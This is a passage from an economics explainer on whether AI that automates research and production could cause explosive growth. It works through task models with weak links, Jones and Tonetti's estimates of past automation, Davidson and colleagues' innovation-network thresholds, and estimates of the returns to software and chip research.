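| 10 percent | 1,100 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
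| None | 1,100 | 10,100 | Unlimited |

If people must still do 20 percent of the tasks, unlimited digital labour raises research effort to only 2,500, because the tasks left to people limit the total. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, effort stays at 1,100, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Large gains require AI both to do more of the tasks and to become more efficient.

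Tadepalli then lets progress in AI technology, A, improve both. The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ), while efficiency grows as A^η. With fixed hardware and staff, progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

λη > 1−φ (efficiency)

λμ > (1−σ)(1−φ) (capability)

σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks and lies below 1. Both conditions compare an improvement with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The capability condition is easier to meet when σ is higher, since other tasks can then partly make up for those that AI can't do. AI never has to take over every task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

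Each condition holds if its left side divided by its right side is greater than 1. Tadepalli estimates this ratio at 1.07 for efficiency, dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency on fixed tasks (equivalent to about a 2.5-fold improvement a year) by the growth rate of staff at AI companies (about 2.4-fold a year). For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He removes the part of this growth due to bigger training runs, assumes that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work, and gets a ratio of 3.45.

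Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of runaway progress. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, which it was in 80 percent of the simulations.

Tadepalli's efficiency estimate is so close to 1 that counting research effort differently changes the answer. He counts only staff, which gives a ratio of 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues also include experimental computing power and assume that total effort tripled each year. With their figure, his ratio falls to 0.84. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the possibility that experiments delay research, and it still lets quantity replace quality within each task. He thinks this substitution is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, but a hard enough task could raise the Radford problem again.

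### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that 10,000 agents found the solution. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they did so about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. Multiplying agents by hours gives 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each.

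This is probably too high even as a count of hours. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to the Navier–Stokes effort partway through, after a smaller group had spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. If that group started at the same time as the others and most of the 10,000 agents joined only afterwards, they had at most 38 hours to work on Navier–Stokes, and the total is closer to 190 working years.

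The agent-hours were not equal either. OpenAI switched the agents to a version of its model with more training during the project, so an hour near the end may have been worth more than one at the start. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 148,000 per agent-hour if the full 880,000 is right. No mathematician writes that much in an hour, but a mathematician may need far fewer words to reach the same idea.

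Duplication matters even more. If λ were 0.5, 10,000 agents working in parallel would achieve only as much as 100 working without duplication, so 88 hours of their work would equal 4.4 working years instead of 440. Nobody has measured λ for this system. OpenAI tried to reduce duplication by giving groups different versions of the problem, encouraging them to try different approaches, and later passing the best insights from one group to another. Some groups looked for a proof that fluid motion always stays smooth, while others looked for a case where it breaks down. A person who already knew which approach would work could have skipped much of this effort.

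The Euler result took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. That is less than 1 percent of the Navier–Stokes figure, but OpenAI decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of the Euler result and gave it to the agents as a starting point. The agent-hours also leave out the work of the people who chose the problems and moved the agents between them, and the cost of training the model.

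Money is a somewhat better unit because it can measure agents of different speeds, and the people and hardware behind them, on a single scale. The software developer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share is about $6.5 million, or a little over $7 per agent-hour. But OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model and has not published what it costs to run.

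## How far unautomated tasks hold growth back

Digital workers add output only in the tasks they can do, and the tasks left to people may limit growth. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey gives this as the main reason economists expect so much less from AI than AI researchers do. His example is an early version of *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), by Charles Jones, who developed the semi-endogenous model, and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. In that version, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

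### How a task model works

A task model divides production into tasks, such as tilling soil or checking an invoice. Firms give each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less. Total output is

Y = (Σ a_i Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y_i is the amount of task i that the economy performs and a_i is the weight of that task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above 1, enough of one task can replace any other. If it is below 1, every task is essential.

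Suppose there are two tasks of equal weight and σ is 0.5. The equation becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/Y_1 + 0.5/Y_2)

If both tasks are at 1, output is also 1. Raising the first task to 10 raises output to 1.8, and raising it to infinity raises output only to 2. The second task is a weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

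Aghion and colleagues used essential tasks of this kind to revise Zeira's model, in which automation raises both growth and capital's share of income. In their version, automating more tasks pushes up capital's share, but a second effect offsets this. Whatever machines make becomes cheap, and because it can't replace the remaining tasks, more of each year's income goes to the people who still do them.

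Growth then depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks. If it halves, the same workforce can put twice as many people on each remaining task. Output per person more than doubles, because there are also fewer weak links. With σ at 0.3 it rises 2.7-fold, once investment has supplied the machines for the other tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and capital's share of income is stable, output per person grows at

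g_H + x/(1−σ)

where g_H is now the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do. With σ at 0.3 and g_H at zero, an x of 1.4 percent gives growth of 2 percent a year. Growth accelerates only if x rises.

### What perfect machines would add

Suppose machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes. Let s be the share of the economy's costs that those tasks account for today. In competitive markets, s is also their share of the sum inside the large brackets of the production function. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative when σ is below 1, so their part of the sum falls to zero as their output goes to infinity. The sum shrinks to 1−s of its old value, and raising it to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

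new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP, and to all cognitive tasks, which they put at one third of GDP, or half of labour income. The table shows output after automation as a multiple of output before.

| Share of GDP that machines do perfectly | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
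| One third (cognitive tasks) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If σ is 0.3, infinitely good software would therefore raise GDP by less than 1 percent, and infinitely good cognitive work would raise it by 19 percent (the March 2026 draft gives 18). If σ is 0.75, infinitely good cognitive work would raise GDP by about 240 percent. If σ is 1, the gain would be infinite in every row.

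When σ is low, the first increases in the output of cognitive tasks bring most of the gain in GDP. Doubling that output raises GDP by 14 percent, and making it infinite adds only another 5 percentage points. Such an economy gets little from running a billion digital workers instead of a million in the same jobs.

These gains are too low as a forecast, because the formula keeps everyone in their current jobs. People whose cognitive work had become worthless would look for other jobs. If all of them moved into the remaining human tasks, the number of workers on each would double. If they were also as good at those tasks as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 percent instead of 19, even with no new machines. It would still be a one-off rise, equal to about 20 years of ordinary growth.

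Weak links also make failures more damaging. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely 2026) reports a newer result from Jones and Tonetti about tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. If productivity in those tasks rises tenfold, output rises by less than 1 percent, but if it falls tenfold, output immediately drops by 68 percent. The loss depends on σ and on how quickly the economy can respond. The formula gives a loss of 68 percent if σ is 0.2, but 39 percent if σ is 0.3. If firms could freely move workers and machines into the failing task, the loss at a σ of 0.2 would be about 6 percent.

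### The evidence on σ

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in March, partly because of studies that measure how easily firms substitute capital for labour. The preferred estimate in one review of many such studies is 0.3, and two recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, firms can automate more tasks and change how much of each task they do. The measured elasticity includes both responses, so σ, which covers only the second, should be lower.

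They also look at the share of income that goes to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown as computers became cheaper. It rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This supports a σ below 1, but it doesn't distinguish 0.3 from 0.7, and the table shows how much that difference matters.

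### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use American data since 1950 to separate three sources of growth: machines getting better at the tasks they do, people getting better at theirs, and everything else. They write TFP growth as

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' advantage)

The baseline is people's improvement plus everything else, and the machines' advantage is how much faster machines improve than people. Automation has no separate term because a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine and a person would cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, because productivity at the task then improves at the machines' rate.

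To use the equation, the economists needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over. No statistics agency records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it, which they call a "heroic measurement". For each industry, the language model listed at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade, and the economists averaged the answers.

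By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. People did only 19 percent of the tasks in 2023 but earned 58 percent of the income, which is about what we would expect if those tasks were weak links.

The estimate of machines' advantage takes three steps:

1. The productivity of labour, as Jones and Tonetti measure it, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Concentrating people on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points, so the baseline is about −0.1.
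2. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so machines must account for 1.3 points.
3. Capital received 35 percent of income on average. Dividing 1.3 by 0.35 gives an advantage of about 3.6 points a year, after allowing for rounding.

This is a minimum, assuming that firms tend to automate tasks that use more labour than average. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, are often hard for them.

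Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared, because the improving machines would have been doing the same third of the work. That probably overstates the loss because, as they acknowledge, researchers who could not automate new tasks would presumably have worked on something else.

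These results depend heavily on the language model's answers. If the true automation rate was half as high, concentrating people on fewer tasks explains only 1.2 points of the growth in labour productivity. The baseline rises to 1.1, leaving almost no growth to attribute to machines, and the minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, or below zero in the software industry. Changing σ matters less. The advantage is 2.2 points at a σ of 0.1 and 6.2 at 0.5.

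An error of that size is quite possible, because it is hard for anyone to judge whether "management of the factory" was 10 or 35 percent automated in 1957. The draft has no margins of error yet, although Jones and Tonetti plan to produce them by repeating the exercise many times. Its instructions to the language model for the car industry even include a line about considering what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently left over from the instructions for agriculture.

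The main figures have also changed between drafts. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gives an advantage of 5 points or more on a slightly different measure, while the March abstract gives at least 3. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The March draft includes a warning that its numbers may change, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued a later version of *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) in November.

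### Two simulations

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research. Ideas follow the usual idea production function, with λ at 1 and φ at −2, so r is one third. The economy pays for research out of its output, and new ideas make machines better at every task and people slightly better at theirs. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

One simulation assumes that machines keep their historical advantage in private business, while the other assumes machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

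| March 2026 draft | Like private business | Like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | Nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Long run, if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Growth approaches 19 percent | Output infinite before 2060 |
| Long run, if 3 percent of tasks always need people | Growth falls towards 0.5 percent | Growth falls towards 0.5 percent |

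In the first simulation, people are only 13 percent richer in 2060 than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the second, growth explodes, but slowly, about 40 years after the start. The second simulation's dates don't work as a forecast, because its economy was already growing at twice the historical rate in 2020. The simulation describes what might happen after machines everywhere start to improve like computers.

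Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 show growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the computer case, up from nearly 10 percent in the March figures. In the private-business case, growth was only slightly higher than before.

#### Why the two cases differ

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ. It is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when a lasting 1 percent rise in output pays for more research. As with r + d in the simpler models, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The formula is

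Φ = r (θ_L + θ_K × s_K/(1−s_K))

θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which people and machines become more productive when the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent. Capital's long-run share of income, s_K, is about 0.36. Dividing s_K by 1−s_K accounts for the extra machines that a richer economy buys.

Jones and Tonetti set θ_L at 0.5 in both cases. θ_K is 4.13 in the private-business case, which gives a Φ of 0.95, and 9.96 in the computer case, which gives a Φ of 2.06. When Φ is below 1, long-run growth per person is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. With a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, this gives the 19 percent in the table.

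The 19 percent figure is not very reliable because it is sensitive to small changes in Φ. The formula gives 9 percent if Φ is 0.9 and 32 percent if it is 0.97. If capital's long-run share were 38 percent instead of 36, Φ would exceed 1 and growth would eventually explode even in the slow economy. But when Φ is this close to 1, whether slightly above or below, growth changes very slowly, so the result is much more reliable for this century than for the distant future.

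Φ can also be estimated from past growth:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x/(1−σ)) / growth of total output

For private business, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. The returns to research, r, no longer appear in the formula. If ideas are harder to find than economists think, each idea must have contributed more to past growth, and the two errors cancel. Φ is therefore less sensitive to uncertainty about r, but it depends directly on the language model's estimate of the automation rate. Halving that rate, with everything else fixed, lowers Φ to about 0.57 and cuts long-run growth from 19 percent to 1.3 percent.

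#### Why full and partial automation look alike for so long

Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation under three assumptions: machines eventually take over every task, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or 3 percent of tasks always need people. Their examples of work that seems likely to stay human for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

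In the private-business case, the three versions are indistinguishable for 75 years because they differ only in what happens to the last few percent of tasks, which the economy takes a long time to reach. If the human share fell by 1.7 percent a year, it would take about 109 years to go from 19 percent to 3 percent. Automation speeds up in the simulation, so the paths separate somewhat sooner.

So being sure that machines will one day do everything is not reason enough alone to expect fast growth this century, and several decades of ordinary growth would be only weak evidence against eventual full automation. In the computer case, the last few percent of tasks matter within a working lifetime.

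Jones expects the future to lie somewhere between business as usual and a dramatic acceleration. In his essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. According to the disclosure in the essay's Chinese translation (2026), Anthropic approached Jones about a job after he finished the essay, and he has worked there as a paid employee, while on leave, since 30 June 2026.

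### Whether AI will automate one task at a time

Besiroglu disagreed with Clancy, arguing that a general AI system, unlike earlier machines, could take over many tasks at once. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar objection to Jones and Tonetti. It adds that their data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect.

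The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce his growth forecast if they used his assumptions about automation, and that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human.

Under the growth formula, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over about 21 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, 12 times the historical rate. This assumes that σ is 0.3 and that people improve by 0.5 percent a year. At that rate of automation, the human share of tasks would fall from 19 percent to 1 percent in about 14 years.

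The pace is conceivable for work on a computer, where one new AI model can improve at thousands of tasks overnight. The case for physical work is much weaker. The blogger relies partly on METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and assumes the pattern extends to robots. But METR's tasks are mostly software. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which has taken more than 20 years to develop since the 2005 DARPA contest. For most of that time, developers did not have today's general-purpose AI, so self-driving cars are not a clean test either.

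The computer simulation only partly answers the objection. Machines improve faster in it, but they still move smoothly from easier tasks to harder ones. Neither simulation includes a sudden jump in the number of tasks machines can do.

### Whether firms can reorganise around a weak link

Studies of σ use data from firms that arranged their work around human employees. A firm designed for digital workers might do without some of the tasks that now seem essential. An online shop, for example, needs neither cashiers nor robots to scan groceries. If such reorganisation raised σ from 0.3 to 0.75, the gain from perfect cognitive work would be 12 times as large.

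Jones and Tonetti take a different approach to new ways of working. In their model, tilling the soil is one task, whether people do it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a GPS-guided tractor. A better procedure raises productivity in the task without changing σ. The cashier example fits too, since taking payment is still a task, but a machine now does it. Much of what looks like a higher σ may therefore be faster automation.

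American firms have spent decades reorganising around computers, yet computers' share of income still fell after 2000. This is evidence against σ being above 1, even when firms have time to adapt. It is weaker evidence about digital workers, who could do many jobs that a computer without AI could not.

Programming is an early example of a weak link inside an industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and test the product. The task formula produces this gap if coding makes up about half the cost of a release when σ is 0.3, or a little over a third when σ is 0.5.

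We can't determine σ from the study, because different cost shares fit different values. Coding activity is also a loose measure of useful code, so some of the gap may be extra code that nobody needed. The firms had only recently adopted the tools, and releases may catch up if AI takes over reviewing and testing as well, but may not if deciding what to build remains the limit.

### Whether research can target the bottlenecks

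In the simulations, each new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task they can do, so a task that is a thousand times harder for machines than another stays that much harder. Real inventors choose what to work on, and a weak link is an attractive target because so much money goes to it. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, the average task that people still do earns about six times as much income as the average automated one. Research that follows such rewards, which economists call directed innovation, could shorten the long tail of hard tasks.

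But inventors have always had this incentive. Wages were already the largest cost in most businesses in 1950, and firms have tried to save labour ever since. The measured automation rate of 1.7 percent a year came from research aimed, at least partly, at expensive human work. Adding directed innovation to the model without recalibrating it would count some of that research twice.

Digital researchers could still change the rate. Human research moves towards a new bottleneck only as fast as people retrain or students choose a different field, whereas a company can reassign thousands of digital researchers in an afternoon. If their work makes x rise fast enough, bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth, a result also found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). Targeted research would help least where the obstacle is not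 technical, as in professional sport, where spectators pay to watch people.

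## Why a single stock of ideas may be too simple

Jones and Tonetti's simulations, like most earlier models, contain one stock of ideas. Research on any subject adds to the stock, and a larger stock improves every machine. But AI research improves AI much faster than it improves farming or medicine, and better AI, unlike better crops, also increases the supply of digital researchers. A model with a single stock has to represent all of this with one number, r, for the returns to research.

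The value of r differs widely between technologies. With r at 0.32, permanently doubling research effort eventually raises technology by 25 percent. For computer chips, r is around 5, so the same doubling eventually makes them 32 times as good. This is consistent with Bloom and colleagues' finding that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise over four decades is only about 7 percent a year, while chip density doubled every two years, or about 35 percent a year. So although chip research became much harder, each extra percent of effort still went with about 5 percent of improvement.

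In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI can speed up research only by making the whole economy richer. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey suggests using several stocks of ideas instead of one, each with its own effect on output. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek have built a semi-endogenous model of this kind, in which research in one sector can make research in the others more productive. They call the links between sectors an innovation network.

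### Two technologies that speed each other up

Suppose that an AI company spends a fixed amount on chips. The amount of digital labour it can run is

D = S × H

where S is now the efficiency of its software and H is the amount of computation that a dollar buys. Doubling either one doubles D.

Let f_S be the share of tasks in software research that machines do, and f_H the same share in chip research. In the simplest version of the model, σ is 1, so no task is a bottleneck. Then f_S is also the percentage by which effort in software research rises when digital labour rises by 1 percent. If r_S and r_H are the returns to research in the two fields, a lasting 1 percent rise in digital labour eventually improves software by f_S r_S percent and chips by f_H r_H percent. Both improvements add to digital labour, so growth accelerates if

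f_S r_S + f_H r_H > 1

For example, suppose machines do all software research, with r_S at 0.9, and a tenth of chip research, with r_H at 5. Software then contributes 0.9 and chips contribute 0.5. Neither feedback loop could sustain itself alone, but together they can, because their contributions add up to 1.4.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, an earlier note by Davidson and different co-authors, uses the same addition. It gives software alone about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress once AI does all the research. Adding chip technology raises the figure to 75 percent, and adding robots that build chip factories raises it to 90 percent. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The loops could also fail together, because r would be low in all of them if extra intelligence helped research very little.

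### The condition for a whole economy

In a growing economy, spending on chips rises with output, Y. Digital labour therefore grows at the combined rate of software, chips and output:

g_D = g_S + g_H + g_Y

Each of these depends in turn on digital labour. Software grows at f_S r_S g_D and chips at f_H r_H g_D, as before. Output grows for two reasons. Digital workers produce goods, which adds f_Y g_D, where f_Y is the share of production tasks that machines do. They also do a share f_A of all other research, which improves general technology, A, at the rate f_A r_A g_D. Better technology makes the economy richer, and it then buys more machines, so this term is divided by 1−α, as in Solow's model. Adding everything up shows that digital labour more than reproduces its own growth if

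f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

Davidson and colleagues set r_S at about 1, r_H at 5 and r_A at 0.32. Labour's share of income, 1−α, is 0.6, so the last term is f_A times 0.53. The table shows what each kind of work contributes to the total in three cases.

| Work | 13.3 percent automated everywhere | 17 percent in software and chip research only | All software research, 5 percent elsewhere |
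|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.13 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| All other research | 0.07 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.33 |

In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth starts to accelerate once machines do only about 13 percent of the tasks throughout the economy, or 17 percent in two fields of research. In the single-stock model, machines had to do most of the work in both production and research. Davidson and colleagues call growth "explosive" if its rate keeps rising, even if it is still far below 30 percent a year.

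Chip research accounts for two thirds of the total in the first case and more than four fifths in the second, so the low thresholds depend mainly on r_H. Its value is 5 if the whole improvement in chips is credited to research effort of every kind, including equipment. In the earlier note, Davidson and colleagues assumed that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to chip research, which lowers r_H to about 3. They then doubled it to 6, because more computing power also lets developers train more capable AI models, and cut it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. They lowered it further, without giving a number, because some experts think the present way of making chips is nearing its physical limits. The threshold for automation everywhere rises from 13 to 18 percent if r_H is 3, and to 28 percent if it is only 1.

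A better chip design also adds no digital labour until a factory has made the chips, whereas a company can install better software on all its machines in a day. The condition leaves out this delay, which affects how soon growth accelerates but not whether it does.

### A singularity in six years

In the simulation in the table's last column, machines take over all software research and 5 percent of the work everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years. In the single-stock model, output takes 82 years to become infinite, even though machines do all the work in the economy.

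The main reason for the difference is how fast software already improves. Consider software alone, with a fixed stock of chips, all research automated and λ at 1. The blow-up formula used earlier then gives

t = 1 / ((1 − 1/r_S) g)

where g is the initial growth rate. Software for language models has recently improved about threefold a year, which corresponds to a g of 1.1. With r_S at 1.2, software reaches infinity after five and a half years. A technology with the same returns that started out improving by 5 percent a year would take 120 years. The date is also very sensitive to r_S. At 1.05 it moves from five and a half years to 19, and at 1 or below it never arrives.

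The simulation also starts with no automation and jumps straight to the new level. Real companies automate research gradually, so the six years have no clear starting date, and AI tools have already contributed to the recent pace of progress. A very high investment rate speeds things up further by quickly turning extra output into chips. Finally, the simulation has no bottlenecks, so machines that do 5 percent of the tasks in chip research can raise its output without limit, even though people still do the other 95 percent.

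Limits on parallel work could delay the date even if machines did everything. *AI software progress*, by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, describes a July 2026 report that Trammell wrote for the organisation. Trammell argued that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. In the usual idea production function, a sudden, very large increase in researchers brings a nearly unlimited burst of progress. Trammell has proposed an equation that removes this burst because existing software limits how much a larger research workforce can achieve at any moment, but the equation is harder to estimate from data.

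### Estimating the returns in software

Since r_S is close to 1, fully automating software research brings the economy almost exactly to the threshold. A modest error in r_S could therefore reverse the conclusion about whether software alone can cross it.

Chess programs provide some of the best data. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) measured how much less computation each new version of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, needed to play as well as an older one between 2013 and 2024. Progress was fairly steady apart from a jump in 2020, when the developers added neural networks. They estimate r at 0.825 for Stockfish. For computer vision, their 90 percent range runs from 0.82 to 2.42. Estimates for other software vary even more, from 1.1 for linear programming to 3.5 for one class of problem solvers.

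The answers depend on who counts as a researcher. For a chess engine, the researchers could be the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow group starts small and grows much faster, so the same progress seems to have taken a larger increase in effort, and the estimate of r is lower. Some of the progress attributed to people in a head count may also have come from computing power for experiments.

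Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than the assumption that effort has no effect. Often, no available measure does. Research may still contribute to progress, but its effect is hard to detect because effort and progress both tend to rise smoothly over time. The data therefore provide little information about the exact value of r.

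Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two approaches for language models. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers, as earlier work had done for computer vision and reinforcement learning. The central estimate of r is above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large for each. Ideas also cross between fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision, so counting only papers about language misses some of the research effort behind language models.

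Their second approach uses OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. If software improves at a constant rate, r_S is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by a weighted average of the growth rates of the two inputs:

r_S = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Here software efficiency grows at a rate of 1.1, computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. The weight of 0.67 is Ho and Whitfill's estimate of computing power's share of research spending, and is the average of two figures. The first is 59 percent, from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. The second is about 75 percent, after adjusting for staff who do no research and for pay in shares.

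Davidson and colleagues instead give a range of 1.2 to 1.8 for frontier laboratories in section 5.4 of their paper on innovation networks, citing Ho and Whitfill. The true value could well be above 0.96. OpenAI also draws on academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including that research would lower the growth rate of the inputs and raise r_S. But nobody has measured software efficiency year by year, so the 1.1 is only an average over a period in which progress may have sped up.

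#### What happens if experiments are scarce

These estimates describe what happened when staff and computing power grew together. Automating research increases only labour. Ho and Whitfill conclude that if labour has a weight of one third in software research, as the OpenAI figures suggest, the relevant returns are a third as large. All their estimates then fall below 1, and the top of the range drops from 1.8 to 0.6.

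In the six-year simulation, this change would lower software's contribution from 1 to 0.33 and the total from 1.33 to 0.66, so growth would not accelerate. Reaching the threshold would then take about 10 percent automation outside software research instead of 5. But better and more plentiful chips also make more experiments possible, and accounting for this lowers the figure to about 6 percent. So if machines can take over even a modest part of chip research and production, it matters much less whether software could have sustained the acceleration by itself.

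This calculation still assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu's evidence doesn't settle whether it can, and if it can't, r_S no longer matters.

### How fast automation must advance

The low thresholds in the table depend on the assumption that σ is 1. In that case, if machines do 13 percent of the tasks, a thousandfold rise in digital labour raises research effort about 2.5-fold, and effort keeps rising as digital labour grows. If σ is 0.5, every task is essential, and even unlimited digital labour raises effort by only 32 percent, so a fixed 13 percent of tasks could never produce lasting acceleration.

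Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Suppose that digital labour is already abundant, and that people's share of the tasks falls by μ percent whenever digital labour rises by 1 percent. The growth formula for essential tasks then implies that research effort rises by roughly μ/(1−σ) percent, and this ratio replaces f in the condition for acceleration. Acceleration now depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks, rather than on how many they already do.

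If σ is 0.5, μ must be about 0.07 to match a constant f of 13.3 percent everywhere. Each doubling of digital labour then has to remove about 4.5 percent of the tasks that people still do, compared with about 6 percent if σ is 0.3.

Digital labour has been doubling quickly. If computing capacity doubles every ten months and software becomes three times as efficient every year, digital labour grows almost sevenfold a year. Machines would then have to take over 12 to 16 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, across production and every kind of research, which is seven to ten times the rate that Jones and Tonetti measured for the American economy since 1950. That rate would have to rise as growth accelerated.

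Automation might also fail to keep up because extra copies of an AI model can do only the tasks that the original could do. Humans stop being needed for a task only when a more capable model replaces the current one, or when robots or other equipment make existing abilities useful in new places. Extra copies help only indirectly, by doing the research that produces a better model.

### What companies have measured so far

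In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a public measure of the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude led 26 percent of this work at the company in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

If f_S were 26 percent and r_S were 1, software research would contribute 0.26 to the condition for acceleration. The remaining 0.74 could come from machines doing about 15 percent of chip research, with no automation anywhere else.

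But the measure covers work that Claude led under human supervision, whereas f_S counts tasks that machines can do without people. If each project takes an hour of a supervisor's time, a company that doubles its copies of Claude without adding supervisors can't double its projects. A related problem, which Coey raises in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, is that growth models usually treat people and machines as substitutes within each task, while people often use AI to produce something jointly.

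The model and Anthropic's estimate also weight tasks differently. The model weights each task by how much it matters to research. When AI makes some kinds of work very cheap, a company does much more of them, including experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. This extra work can raise Claude's share of the total without replacing much of what people did. Anthropic also used ratings from its own models to make the estimate. The figure covers one AI company, so it provides no information about f_H, f_A or f_Y.

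Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still lags far behind them in choosing goals. The work left to people, such as choosing which experiments to run, looks essential, because running a badly chosen experiment faster adds little.

AI has sped up research less than the amount of work it does might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and internal systems. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Essential tasks that people still do could explain this. If machines did 26 percent of the tasks at no cost and people moved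 to the rest, research effort would rise at most 1.8-fold with σ at 0.5, and 1.5-fold with σ at 0.3. But a larger share of tasks done by slower machines would fit just as well, so the speed-up doesn't determine f_S.

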